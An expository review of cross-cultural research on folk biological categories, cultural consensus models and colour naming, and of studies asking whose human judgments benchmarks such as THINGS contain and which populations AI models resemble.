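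Anindilyakwa has no word for "bird", only *wurrajija*, which covers birds, bats and most insects. In San Miguel Tiltepec, another Zapotec village, Alcántara-Salinas, Ellen and colleagues found four named groups above the generics: animals of the night, animals seen on the ground, low fliers and high fliers (*Alternative ways of representing Zapotec and Cuicatec folk classification of birds*, 2013). Butterflies belong with the low-flying birds, worms belong with the birds on the ground, and some birds belong to two groups. These categories depend on where and when people see a bird, so its ancestry and measurements would be a poor guide to them.

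## How much do experts, students and cultures differ in their categories?

Researchers usually build a folk taxonomy by averaging the judgments of many people. The average is a sensible standard only if those people largely agree, and it represents humans in general only if people elsewhere agree with them too. Starting in the 1990s, the anthropologist Scott Atran, the psychologist Douglas Medin and their colleagues tested both conditions. They compared US college students, who know little about wildlife, with the Itza' Maya of Guatemala, who farm and hunt in a rainforest, and with Americans who work with trees or watch birds.

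### Students and Maya sort mammals

López, Atran and colleagues (1997) asked University of Michigan students and Itza' adults to sort cards representing the mammals of their own regions. Each person put together the animals that "go together by nature", then merged and split the piles to form a tree (Coley, Medin and colleagues, 1996, *Inductive Reasoning in Folkbiological Thought*).

Agreement was high within each population, and most of the mammal names each used corresponded to a scientific species. Atran (2002), in *Modular and cultural factors in biological understanding*, reports that this was true of 30 of the 40 Michigan names (75%) and 36 of the 42 Itza' names (86%).

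Above that level, the trees differed. The students sorted almost entirely by appearance, especially size. Many of the Itza' put spider monkeys, howler monkeys, kinkajous and coatis together because they climb, and kept the otter apart because it lives in water. Zoologists instead place kinkajous and coatis with raccoons, and otters with weasels.

The students and the Itza' also reasoned differently from their trees. In one problem, the researchers told students that wolves and deer have one disease and that wolves and coyotes have another, then asked which disease all the other mammals on an island have. A standard psychological model favours the disease of wolves and deer, because that pair covers the mammals better. It defines how well a set of examples $P$ covers a category $C$ as

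$$\text{coverage}(P, C) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} \max_{p \in P} \text{sim}(p,c).$$

Suppose the only mammals are wolves, coyotes, deer and moose. Let the similarity be 0.9 between wolves and coyotes and between deer and moose, 0.3 for every other pair, and 1 between an animal and itself. Wolves and coyotes together have a coverage of (1 + 1 + 0.3 + 0.3)/4 = 0.65, while wolves and deer have a coverage of (1 + 0.9 + 1 + 0.9)/4 = 0.95.

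The students chose the more varied pair 96% of the time, compared with 35% for the Itza', which is reliably less than the 50% expected from guessing. The Itza' explained their choices by how diseases spread. One woman thought a disease of rats and mice would spread more easily than one of tapirs and squirrels, because rats and mice are close companions, while tapirs and squirrels would probably need something like a bat to bite them.

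The Itza' do understand the value of a varied sample. When the researchers asked how they would check corn before buying several bags, they preferred checking one cob from each of two bags to checking two cobs from the same bag. But they treated the unfamiliar disease as a real disease, while the students treated it as an abstract property. A model could therefore reproduce the Itza' tree and still draw the students' inferences from it, so matching the tree's distances is limited evidence that a model uses its categories as people do.

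### Knowledge or culture?

The students and the Itza' differ in age, schooling and way of life as well as in knowledge. To separate these factors, Medin, Lynch and colleagues (1997) studied taxonomists, landscapers and park maintenance workers in the Chicago area, all with at least ten years' experience with trees. Taxonomists and maintenance workers sorted the trees largely by physical features, though the two groups weighted those features differently. Landscapers sorted them by practical use, but didn't rely on those groupings when they reasoned about trees. A single sorting task may therefore miss categories that a person uses for other purposes.

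Coley and colleagues compare the experts' answers about tree diseases with the earlier answers about mammals:

| Group | Items | Chose the more varied pair |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan students | mammals | 96% |
| Taxonomists | trees | 86% |
| Landscapers | trees | 71% |
| Itza' Maya | mammals | 35% |
| Maintenance workers | trees | 27% |

Almost all the maintenance workers expected a disease of two birches to affect more kinds of tree than a disease of a pine and a willow. They often explained that birches catch diseases easily and that people plant them widely, so the birch disease would have more chances to spread.

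Atran and colleagues claim that Americans who know about nature respond more like Maya villagers than like US students. The maintenance workers fit this claim very well, but the taxonomists' choices were much closer to the students'. Atran and colleagues can reply that the two groups may make the same choice for different reasons, since experts who prefer varied examples tend to reason from evolution or other causes, while students go by superficial resemblance. Even so, people who know a lot about trees don't all reason the same way.

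Birds allow a cleaner comparison, because Bailenson and colleagues (2002) gave students, US birdwatchers and Itza' the same pictures. One set showed 104 species from the Chicago area and the other 104 from lowland Guatemala. Atran and colleagues give the average correlation between a person's tree and the scientific one:

| | Students | Birdwatchers | Itza' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago-area birds | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
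| Guatemalan birds | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

The Itza' had no training in biology and didn't know the Chicago birds, but they sorted them slightly more like scientists than the students did. Birdwatchers may have learned part of the scientific order from field guides, but that can't explain the Itza' result. The three populations differed mostly in their broader groups. At the genus level, people kept related birds together about 70% of the time, with no reliable difference between populations.

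When explaining their inferences about birds, American birdwatchers and the Itza' Maya mentioned where a bird lives more often than American students did, and how typical it is less often. But the Itza' cited behaviour and ecology more than either American group. Knowledge seems to explain part of the difference between the students and the Itza', and something about Itza' life or culture seems to explain another part.

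People who live among the same species can still have different ideas about them. Atran and colleagues also studied two groups of settlers in the Itza' forest, Q'eqchi' Maya from the highlands and Spanish-speaking Ladinos. Both groups thought that plants help animals but that animals don't help plants, whereas the Itza' thought that animals could help or harm plants.

Judgments of typicality, or how good an example something is of its category, differ in a similar way. The Itza' choose striking and important animals as the best examples, whereas psychologists had long held that the best example is the one most similar to the other members. The Itza' "true snake" is the fer-de-lance, a large and deadly viper, and their "true bird" is the ocellated turkey, a showy game bird. US tree experts likewise rated trees by ideals, giving higher ratings to tall trees and lower ratings to those with weak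 limbs.

The contrast with students is less sharp for trees. In *Tall is typical*, Lynch, Coley and Medin (2000) asked 24 tree experts and 20 novices to rate 48 trees. The two groups gave different ratings, but similarity to other trees didn't determine either group's ratings.

Medin and Atran conclude in *The Native Mind* that results from psychology's usual samples often don't generalise to humanity at large. For animals and plants, this is a good reason not to treat students as representative of everyone. But students aren't unusual in every respect, since taxonomists made choices similar to theirs and birdwatchers often gave similar reasons.

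### The level at which people name things

In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues looked for the basic level, the level of category that people name most readily. According to *Generic Species and Basic Levels* (Atran, Estin and colleagues, 1997), Rosch expected US students to treat "maple" and "trout" as basic, but her tests pointed to "tree" and "fish". The exceptions were very familiar animals, such as dogs and chickens.

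Atran and colleagues report the same gap in later work, between Northwestern University students and the Itza' Maya. The students mostly identified trees and birds only as "tree" or "bird", while the Itza' overwhelmingly gave more specific names. The students could easily draw a generic bird, but the Itza' would draw only particular kinds.

The level people use can also change within one language. In quotations from the *Oxford English Dictionary*, the use of names like "oak" fell by 50% after the 19th century, while the use of "tree" fell by only 26%. Atran and colleagues regard the students' broad basic level as a degenerate form of the normal one. Their evidence supports the shift, but calling the finer level normal is a further judgment, since city dwellers may have little use for it.

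People don't necessarily reason about things at the level they use to name them. In Atran's experiment, Maya and Midwestern Americans both preferred to make inferences at the generic rank, such as oak. They were far more willing to extend a property from white oaks to all oaks than from oaks to all trees. So Americans seem to expect oaks to share hidden properties even if they would just call an oak a tree.

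Coley and colleagues suggest that Americans learn this from language, because a name like "white oak" shows that "oak" is the important level. Atran objects that the pattern is the same for "toy poodle", "poodle" and "dog", where the word "poodle" gives no such clue. Whatever the explanation, "the basic level" can mean either the level people use to name things or the level they prefer for inferences, and these differ for US students.

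*Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models* (Sawyer, Roberts and Moore, 2025) tested whether AI models have a basic level and whether acting as experts moves them away from it. The researchers used Llama 3.2 Vision and Molmo 7B-D, two small open models that take both images and text. They showed each model 28,250 photographs, 50 from each of 565 categories, and asked it to describe the main subject in minimal words. Llama's answers contained the category's label 60% of the time and Molmo's 52%. When the prompt first made the model declare itself an expert on the subject, the figures fell to 54% and 49%. The researchers conclude that the models prefer the basic level, as people do, and move away from it when acting as experts.

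The labels come from Ecoset, an image collection whose makers chose categories by how often people use the words and how concrete the words are. The labels include "antelope" and "anteater", which are closer to folk generics than to life-forms like "bird" and "fish". The study included no human descriptions of the same photographs, so it can't show whether the models name things at the students' basic level, the Itza' basic level or somewhere between.

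The scoring also makes the expert effect hard to interpret. A finer name often contains the broader one, so "giant anteater" would count as a use of "anteater". An answer without the label could be finer, broader, a synonym or wrong. The expert introduction also used up part of each answer's 30-token limit. A drop of three to six points could reflect a shift towards finer categories, but doesn't establish one. A better test would show the same local trees to students, Itza' and models, and record the rank of every name they give.

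### Does a group share one set of answers?

Before averaging people's trees, Atran and colleagues checked that the members of each group agreed well enough for a single tree to represent them. They took the idea from the cultural consensus model, which Romney, Weller and Batchelder developed in *Culture as Consensus* (1986) because anthropologists in the field often know neither the right answers to their questions nor which people know them.

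The model assumes that one answer key applies to the whole group and that people answer independently. Person $i$ knows any given answer with probability $D_i$, called that person's competence, and otherwise guesses evenly among $L$ options. Two people both know an answer with probability $D_iD_j$. If at least one of them is guessing, they still match with probability $1/L$. Therefore

$$P(\text{match}) = D_iD_j + \frac{1-D_iD_j}{L}.$$

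The researcher can observe $M_{ij}$, the share of questions on which two people match, and solve for the product of their competences:

$$D_iD_j = \frac{L M_{ij}-1}{L-1}.$$

Romney and colleagues tried this on 41 students who answered 40 true-or-false general-knowledge questions. Two of the students, here called Ben and Cal, gave the same answer to 34 of the 40 questions, a share of 0.85, so the product of their competences is 2 × 0.85 − 1 = 0.70. A third, Ann, matched Ben on 27 questions and Cal on 25, which gives products of 0.35 and 0.25.

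That is enough to calculate all three competences. The square of Ben's competence is 0.35 × 0.70 / 0.25 = 0.98, so Ben's is 0.99, Cal's is 0.71 and Ann's is 0.35. The real answer key, which this calculation doesn't use, gives 0.80 for Ben and Cal and 0.35 for Ann after correcting for guesses. An estimate from three people is rough. Fitting all 41 students together gives 0.78 for Ben, 0.74 for Cal and 0.33 for Ann, and across the whole sample the estimates correlate at 0.93 with those from the real key.

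The model then works out the answers by giving more weight to the more competent people. It got 39 of the 40 right. On the remaining question, most students wrongly believed that the star of *Spartacus* was called Burton. This is an error in a general knowledge test, but researchers studying folk categories want to record such shared beliefs.

To check whether there is a single answer key, the researcher examines the whole table of corrected matches. If the model is right, every entry should be close to the product of two people's competences, so one pattern should account for nearly all the structure in the table. Factor analysis measures each pattern's strength by its eigenvalue. The largest eigenvalue should be several times the next, and everyone should have a positive weight on the main pattern. For the 41 students, the two largest eigenvalues were 13.95 and 2.71, a ratio of about five.

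In the bird study, Atran and colleagues required a ratio above three and a main pattern that explained more than half the variance. Students, birdwatchers and Itza' each met both requirements. Bird trees record distances rather than true-or-false answers, so the formula for guessing doesn't apply directly, but the check for a single dominant pattern does.

Romney and colleagues also found that people in a Guatemalan town shared an answer key for one question about diseases but not for another. When 24 people classified 27 diseases as contagious or not, the main pattern in their answers explained 69% of the variance and the next only 8%. But when 23 people said which diseases needed "hot" or "cold" remedies, a traditional distinction, the two strongest patterns explained 23% and 20%, and 11 people had negative weights on the main one. The other 12 might have formed a subculture with its own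 key, but their answers also failed the test for a shared key when the researchers analysed them separately.

A failed test can mean that people lack shared knowledge of the subject, that the sample mixes groups with different answers, or that the questions don't belong together. In any of these cases, the average answers may not represent anyone's views, and it is unclear what a model's match with them means.

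A sample can pass the test even when groups within it differ. Atran and colleagues pooled the Itza' and Ladino answers about plants and animals, and the combined sample passed with a ratio of 10.4, although the two groups disagreed about whether animals help plants. Ladinos whom others often named as forest experts had an average competence of 0.73, close to the Itza' average of 0.75, while the other Ladinos averaged 0.59. Atran and colleagues take this as a sign that Ladinos learn about the forest from the Itza'. But competence here means closeness to the shared pattern, so a minority with good reasons for classifying things differently would also score low.

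### Variation among Americans

In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (2023), Marti, Wu and colleagues looked for stable differences between people in one country. They recruited 1,799 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk and asked half about animals and half about politicians. Each person in the animal half got one target animal and 36 pairs made from nine others, and chose the animal in each pair that was more similar to the target. One question was whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. Every question appeared twice, and people gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases.

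The researchers then grouped people with similar patterns of answers, using a statistical method that allows for this inconsistency and prefers fewer groups. They estimated how many groups the sample had missed with a formula that ecologists use to estimate the number of unseen species. They concluded that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty variants of meaning in the population. People were mostly unaware of this and overestimated how many others would agree with them.

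Marti and colleagues also report that agreement between people averaged 50%, ranging from 33% to 62% across words. They take this to mean that two random people are as likely to disagree as to agree, but that can't be right. If a share $p$ of people choose one of two options, two random people agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which is never below one half. An average of exactly 50% would require an even split on every question, including whether a finch is more like a robin or a whale, and 33% is impossible in a sample of this size. The figure is probably some other measure of reliability. The estimate of ten to thirty variants doesn't depend on it.

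A variant here is a pattern of similarity judgments, and two people can have different variants just because one compares animals by habitat and the other by ancestry. The ten animals include a penguin, a seal, a dolphin and a whale, which group differently by habitat than by ancestry, so a list of ten songbirds might produce fewer variants. Marti and colleagues accept that similarity judgments don't fully capture a concept, but argue that stable differences in them must still reflect some difference in how people think.

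The result is compatible with the strong consensus in the bird study. Asking what goes together "by nature" probably encourages people to use the same kind of similarity, and individuals can still differ in many stable ways when a shared pattern explains just over half the variance.

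## Whose judgments do human benchmarks contain, and whom do models resemble?

The main set of human judgments for testing image models is THINGS, which covers 1,854 objects with one photograph each. Martin Hebart and colleagues collected its 4.7 million odd-one-out choices from about 12,000 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The first release contained 1.46 million choices, all from workers in the United States. The judgments therefore come largely from Americans who do small paid tasks online, much like the people Marti and colleagues studied.

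The 1,854 objects form about 1.06 billion triplets. The 4.7 million choices cover less than half a percent of them, and each worker made about 390 choices on average. The pooled choices are enough to estimate how similar the workers as a group find two objects, but one worker's choices are too few to map that person's judgments. Two workers also rarely saw the same triplet, so researchers can't easily check whether the pool shares one pattern, a check Atran and colleagues made before averaging people's bird trees.

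To turn the choices into similarities, researchers can give each object a list of numbers, $x_i$, and adjust the lists until they predict the choices. The probability that people pair $i$ with $j$ and leave out $k$ is

$$P(k \text{ is odd}) = \frac{e^{x_i \cdot x_j}}{e^{x_i \cdot x_j}+e^{x_i \cdot x_k}+e^{x_j \cdot x_k}}.$$

Suppose the similarity $x_i \cdot x_j$ is 1 for bat and mouse, 0.5 for bat and swallow, and 0 for mouse and swallow. The formula gives a 51% chance that people leave out the swallow, 31% for the mouse and 19% for the bat. The pooled figure for the mouse would be 31% whether each worker left it out about three times in ten, or about three workers in ten consistently left it out because they group animals by whether they fly.

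### Teaching the pool's judgments to image models

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, used THINGS to change how image models represent objects. They argue that models handle close comparisons, such as between dog breeds, better than broad ones. In one model, photographs of lizards lay close to those of plants and fruit with similar colours, textures or backgrounds.

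Their method, AligNet, starts with a large image model as a "teacher". They fitted a linear transformation to the teacher's representations so that it predicted the workers' choices and how uncertain those choices were. The teacher then matched 61.7% of the choices in the test data, against a noise ceiling of 66.7%. They used the teacher to group ImageNet photographs into clusters, drew triplets with two photographs from one cluster and one from another, and recorded the teacher's probabilities for each triplet. They then trained other image models to reproduce those probabilities, penalizing large changes to the models' original weights. Those models therefore learned from the teacher's extrapolation of the THINGS judgments, not from new human choices.

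To test the result, the team collected a new set of odd-one-out choices, called Levels, from 473 people. It has three kinds of triplet. The human figure in the table is how often one person agreed with the majority of the others.

| Triplets | Models before AligNet | Models after AligNet | Human agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse: three broadly different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Fine: differences within one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
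| Class boundary: which item falls outside a category | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

Scores improved most on the coarse triplets, as the team had predicted. The models' scores there are higher than human agreement, but that doesn't make the models more humanlike than people. If four of five people choose the same image, the five average 80%, while a model that chooses it scores 100%. A model can therefore outscore the average person by always choosing the majority's answer, but it then never represents the minority's judgment.

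Muttenthaler and colleagues used WordNet at a later step, to describe how the models had changed. They took basic and superordinate (broader) categories from the WordNet hierarchy behind ImageNet's labels, choosing ones that fit earlier work in psychology. Photographs from the same basic category tended to move closer together, and those from different superordinate categories tended to move apart. The lizards moved towards other animals. The "human conceptual hierarchy" that they say aligned models reflect is this selection from WordNet. As in the study by Chen and colleagues, the odd-one-out scores are better evidence about people. Muttenthaler and colleagues also accept that human representations may vary between individuals and cultures, but they don't test this.

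Du and colleagues (2025) used the same objects to compare people with a language model, ChatGPT-3.5, and a model that also accepts images, Gemini Pro Vision 1.0. According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026), the study analysed 4.7 million odd-one-out judgments and produced a 66-dimensional space for each of the three. Many of the models' dimensions, such as "animal-related" and "fine-grained pattern", were easy to interpret. The models' spaces closely matched the human one, and also matched activity in brain regions that respond to particular categories, such as faces and places.

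A strong match with one pool of people can't show whether the two models would match another pool equally well. That limit matters more here than the models' age, though both are now several generations old and newer ones may do better or worse. Ramidi and Scharp raise a related doubt about all such results, since a structure shared by many systems may come from the particular human conditions under which people produced the data.

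### Which populations do language models resemble?

To find out whom a model resembles most, researchers need answers to the same questions from many populations. In *Which Humans?* (2023), Atari, Xue and colleagues used the World Values Survey, which asks about subjects such as religion, trust, family and politics. They put its questions to OpenAI's GPT, sampled 1,000 answers to each, and compared the results with those of 94,278 people in 65 nations.

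The researchers measured GPT's similarity to each nation by correlating its answers with people's average answers across the survey's questions. Among the 49 nations with a published measure of cultural distance from the United States, this similarity tended to fall as that distance rose, with a correlation of −0.70. GPT's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and Uruguay, and farthest from those of people in countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan.

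The −0.70 comes from the survey, so it concerns attitudes and not categories, although the paper's abstract attributes it to "cognitive psychological tasks". Culture may not be the main explanation. GPT's similarity to a nation correlated at 0.85 with both the nation's score on the United Nations' Human Development Index and the logarithm of its income per person. Rich countries also publish more of the text that companies train models on, and this analysis can't separate these influences.

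A smaller experiment in the paper does concern categories. In a triad task, people see three words, such as "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", and choose the two most closely related. Hair and beard belong to the same category, while shampoo is used on hair. People in WEIRD societies choose the category pair more often than people elsewhere. Atari and colleagues compared GPT with 31 populations and found it closest to people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland.

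This is another form of the odd-one-out task, so THINGS probably contains some of the same preference for shared categories, and a model trained on it would learn that preference. Itza' participants who grouped monkeys with kinkajous because both climb might choose differently.

*Which Humans?* is now out of date as a description of models. Later studies have examined newer models and tested whether a model's answers change with the language of the prompt, as bilingual people's answers sometimes do.

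*Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, January 2026) compared the American model GPT-4o with the Chinese model ERNIE 4.5, running each task 100 times per model in each language. One task described an employee who kept arriving late and asked the model to rate ten possible causes. Earlier studies had found that North Americans give more weight to the individual's character and East Asians to the group or situation. With Chinese prompts, the two models together shifted in the direction those studies would predict, rating individual causes slightly lower (4.68 against 4.74) and collective causes slightly higher (3.05 against 2.93). But for individual causes, only ERNIE's ratings changed reliably.

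The other task was a triad task with items such as "seagull", "sky" and "dog". East Asians choose relational pairs, such as seagull and sky, more often than Americans do. A higher score means more relational pairs. The pooled scores hardly differed between languages, and Hu and colleagues concluded that language had not changed how the models categorised. But they also report ERNIE's scores separately, and because every condition had 100 runs, GPT-4o's can be calculated.

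| | Chinese prompts | English prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE 4.5 | 5.30 | 6.78 |
| GPT-4o (calculated) | 8.90 | 7.30 |
| Both models | 7.10 | 7.04 |

So the pooled result hides two large changes in opposite directions. GPT-4o's scores shifted in the direction people's would, by more than one standard deviation, and ERNIE's shifted the other way. This makes the study poor evidence that categories stay fixed when the language changes. GPT-4o, the American model, also gave more relational answers overall. These results suggest that neither the prompt's language nor the developer's country reliably predicts whose categories a model will use.

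Sometimes a model's answers don't resemble those of any population. ERNIE was asked in English to imagine being a person and rate how often they would ideally like to feel various calm, positive states. It gave the maximum average rating in all 100 runs. Hu and colleagues attribute this to training that rewards a cheerful, helpful manner. Also, a hundred runs of one model measure how consistent that model is, not how much a population varies.

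More recent models show a similar gap on a different kind of task. *Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?* (Wang, Chersoni and Huang, 2026) describes two people at opposite ends of a table with three plates of fruit. One tells the other to eat "this" or "that" plate of fruit, and the reader must work out which fruit is left. Among 320 native speakers, English speakers distinguished "this" from "that" consistently, but about a third kept their own viewpoint when the other person was speaking. Chinese speakers switched viewpoint easily but were evenly split over what "that" meant. Five models, including GPT-5.1, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, didn't reproduce this difference. The task tests words for location rather than categories, so the result only suggests that fluency in a language isn't enough to give a model its speakers' habits of interpretation.

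### How languages divide colours

Researchers know more about how languages divide colours than how they divide almost anything else. In the late 1970s, fieldworkers for the World Color Survey showed 330 colour chips to about 25 speakers of each of 110 unwritten languages. The speakers named every chip and then pointed to the best example of each name.

*Not All Color Categories Are Equally Stable* (Toganas, Yerkin and colleagues, 2026) summarises research showing that, across more than 110 languages, the best examples of colour terms cluster near the white, black, red, green, yellow and blue that English speakers would choose. Languages differ much more in how many colour terms they have and where the boundaries fall, and many use one word for both green and blue. Berlin and Kay proposed in 1969 that languages gain basic colour terms, up to eleven, in a partly fixed order.

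People also agree more about some colours than others. Toganas and colleagues asked 92 people at a university in Kazakhstan to name 18 shades in Kazakh, Russian or English. Participants called the green shades green 66% of the time, but the yellow shades yellow only 39% of the time. Across all three colours tested, 74% of answers for vivid shades matched the expected colour, compared with 25% for the least saturated shades. A benchmark made of vivid colours will therefore show more human agreement than one made of dull colours, whoever takes part.

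The leading explanation for the pattern across languages is that colour words are efficient. Zaslavsky, Regier and colleagues (2019), in *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding*, set out the theory. A speaker has a meaning $M$ in mind, such as a particular shade, and chooses a word $W$. A listener uses the word to reconstruct what the speaker meant. A language with many precise words makes the reconstruction accurate, but it is more complex to use. An efficient language minimises

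$$F = I(M;W) - \beta\, I(W;U).$$

The first term, complexity, is the number of bits that words carry about the speaker's meaning. The second, accuracy, is the number of bits they carry about the relevant features, $U$, such as position in a colour space. $\beta$ sets the weight of accuracy relative to complexity.

In a small invented example, people need to mention four shades equally often, two reds and two blues. Someone who sees one shade has a slightly blurred impression of it, with 70% of the weight on that shade and 30% on the other shade of the same colour.

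| Naming system | Complexity | Accuracy | $F$ when $\beta = 1.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word for everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One word for the reds, one for the blues | 1 | 1 | −0.20 |
| Two words, each for one red and one blue | 1 | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Four words | 2 | 1.12 | 0.66 |

The system with one word for the reds and one for the blues is the best of the four. A system that mixes the colours uses just as many words but gives the listener little information, and using four words doubles the complexity for only slightly more accuracy. Four words are better only when $\beta$ is above about 8.4.

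In 2018, Zaslavsky, Regier and two colleagues found that this principle explains much of the variation in colour naming across languages. Gradually raising $\beta$ also produced new categories in roughly the order that Berlin and Kay had proposed. If the theory is right, two languages can have very different colour words even though their speakers find the same shades similar. A model could then match speakers' similarity judgments without matching their language's colour names. But the theory assumes that everyone shares one perceptual space, so its success is only indirect evidence that they do.

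### Colour in models

CIE-LAB, a colour space in which distances approximate how different two colours look, gives researchers a standard for colour that doesn't come from any vocabulary. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, October 2026) compares six models with this space. Five of the models process only text, and the sixth also takes images. The models read people's descriptions of colours, such as "dark green" or "verde oscuro", in up to ten languages. The paper then compares tables of similarities much as RSA does, using a measure that is 1 when two tables have the same pattern.

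The match with CIE-LAB was weak. On the two large sets of descriptions, it stayed between about 0 and 0.2, peaked in the early layers, and fell by about 80% by the last layer. The match between languages was stronger, starting between 0.56 and 0.71 and ending between 0.29 and 0.56, depending on the model. Loyola and colleagues conclude that the models learn a geometry of colour language that is partly universal but not strongly perceptual.

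The first half of that conclusion needs some caution. The languages agree most at layer 0, where the model has only looked up a vector for each piece of a word. "Dark green" and "light green" are close there partly because both contain "green", just as "verde oscuro" and "verde claro" share "verde". So the languages could agree because people in different countries use the same basic word for the same range of shades, without the model linking the languages. Comparing the models with a simple count of shared words would test this. The ten languages all have large written literatures, unlike the languages in the World Color Survey.

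The second half is better supported, but it doesn't mean that the models lack information about colour. A probe on one model separated warm colours from cool ones with 96.7% accuracy at layer 6. As with probes for "mammal", a probe can succeed even when distances match only weakly. Loyola and colleagues also argue that a better match with CIE-LAB predicts better performance on colour tasks, and they highlight a correlation of 0.70. But that is one of 120 correlations, and only 12.5% of them were statistically significant, so the evidence for the general claim is weaker than this example suggests.

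Models that take images can name colours directly. In *Color Names in Vision-Language Models*, Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2025) first tested six small open models on the 330 colour chips that Berlin and Kay used. On 111 typical examples of basic colours, the models matched people's names 83% to 100% of the time. Over all 330 chips, they agreed with two computational models of human colour naming only 64% to 83% of the time.

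The researchers then showed the models 957 colours and let them answer freely. The models shared 21 colour terms in English, 22 in Chinese, 13 in Spanish, and only six or seven in Italian, Portuguese and French. Gomez-Villa and colleagues think this reflects how much of each language was in the training data, not differences between the languages themselves.

That seems likely, but the counts include only terms that every model used, so one model with poor French is enough to lower the French total, even if the others name colours as French speakers do. A smaller shared vocabulary in a language therefore doesn't show that any one model has coarser colour concepts in that language. Testing that would require comparing each model's names with the names that speakers of the same language give to the same chips.

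### From colours to containers and animals

Animals have no standard similarity space like the one CIE-LAB provides for colors. Before Zaslavsky and colleagues could test whether names for things other than colors are efficient, they had to build such a space, which meant deciding whose judgments to use.

The study used 192 photographs of household containers. 65 Dutch speakers sorted the photographs into piles, which the researchers used to estimate how similar the containers are. Other people named the containers in Dutch or French. Both languages came close to the theoretical limit of efficiency. The researchers also made 10,000 altered versions of each language by shuffling which containers its words applied to, and every one was less efficient than the real language. But they measured the efficiency of French names using the Dutch speakers' similarity judgments, which they justify with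 earlier evidence that speakers of different languages judge containers much alike.

For animals, they used a database in which Dutch speakers had listed features of 113 kinds of animal, such as "is big" or "is edible". They calculated the most efficient ways to divide these animals into two, three and four categories and compared the results with Brown's order for life-forms. The two-category division separated fish from everything else. The three-category division added a category like "wug" (worms and bugs), and the four-category division split birds from mammals.

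This fits Brown's order only loosely. Fish came early, as Brown's order predicts, but "wug" came too soon and "snake" never appeared, although the database includes snakes. Zaslavsky and colleagues suggest that the Dutch features may explain the mismatch. If so, the efficient categories for animals depend on who describes them, and features listed by Tzeltal or Itza' speakers could produce a different order. Randall and Hunn's doubts about Brown's evidence also apply to this comparison.

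### Aligning a model with more than one group

AligNet moves every model towards a single pooled answer. In *Cultural alignment of machine-vision representations*, Gürkan and Suchow (2022) instead tried to let a model represent several groups that disagree. They extended the cultural consensus model of Romney and colleagues.

In the original model, a group's beliefs are like a list of questions with one answer each, so researchers learn nothing about a question they haven't asked. Gürkan and Suchow replaced the list with a formula. An image network describes item $k$ by a list of numbers, $\phi_k$, and each group $v$ has its own weights, $\omega_v$. The group's consensus about the item is

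$$T_{vk} = \phi_k \cdot \omega_v.$$

The method models each person's rating as their group's consensus plus some error, adjusted for how that person uses the rating scale. One group might give a high weight to face tattoos when judging whether someone looks stylish, while another gives them a negative weight. The method uses the ratings to estimate the weights, the number of groups and who belongs to which, and can then predict each group's opinion of a new image.

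They tested it on more than a million first impressions of 1,000 computer-generated faces, covering 34 traits such as "trustworthy" and "smart". Allowing several groups improved the predictions for every trait. The gain was especially large for whether a face "looks like you", where the answer depends on who is judging.

A follow-up, *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (Gürkan and Suchow, 2023), applied the approach to 40 sets of ratings, adding subjects such as risk, humour and healthy food. None of the 40 was best described by a single consensus, though in 23 of them at least half the people belonged to one group. Allowing several groups raised the share of variation the model explained from 33% to 41% on average. For humour, the method found 12 groups but predicted people's ratings of new jokes no better than before, so some of the extra groups may be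 of little use.

Gürkan and Suchow call these groups "cultures", but their method infers them from patterns in the answers, without using anyone's language, country or occupation. It analyses each trait separately, so two people can share a group for "smart" but not for "trustworthy". The results show that one average often hides stable disagreement, but they don't identify a community that a model is aligned with. To align a model with the Itza', for example, researchers would need to collect Itza' judgments and fit a set of weights to them.

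## How far does the choice of standard change the verdict on a model?

Changing the standard can overturn a more specific conclusion about models without changing a broad one. The best evidence comes from studies that score the same models against different standards, or against one standard with different technical choices.

### Category boundaries and typical members

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer et al., 2025) tested more than 40 language models against norms that American psychologists published in the 1970s. The norms cover 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture, fruit and birds. They record each item's category and how typical the item is of it, so each model can get a score for both.

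For the first score, the researchers sorted each model's vectors with k-means, an algorithm that looks for compact clusters, into as many clusters as there were human categories. They compared the clusters with the categories using adjusted mutual information,

$$\text{AMI} = \frac{I - I_{\text{chance}}}{I_{\text{max}} - I_{\text{chance}}},$$

where $I$ is how much an item's cluster reveals about its category, $I_{\text{chance}}$ is what random clusters would reveal and $I_{\text{max}}$ is what a perfect match would reveal. The average was about 0.45 for the vectors at the models' input layer and 0.55 at each model's best layer. The second figure is slightly generous, because the researchers chose the best layer by this same score. BERT-large, a small model from 2018, reached 0.60 and so matched or beat models a hundred times its size.

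The second score compares how close an item is to its category's name in the model, such as "robin" to "bird", with how typical people think the item is. The correlation was 0.38 at BERT's input layer but below 0.15 for most models of the type behind today's chatbots. The layers that separated the categories best did worse on typicality than the input layer. So the same norms support the claims that models have human-like categories and that those categories lack a human-like internal structure.

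The second claim may depend on how researchers measure typicality. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues, 2025) cites one study that found correlations of 0.24 to 0.41 using sentences like "football is a sport", and another that found 0.60 to 0.64 using typicality ratings from ChatGPT. These studies used different models, so the method may not explain the whole gap. Pedrotti and colleagues also asked 365 Italian speakers to list kinds of 187 everyday things, such as dogs and pasta, and found that language models matched the speakers poorly. The mismatch therefore isn't confined to English or to one set of norms.

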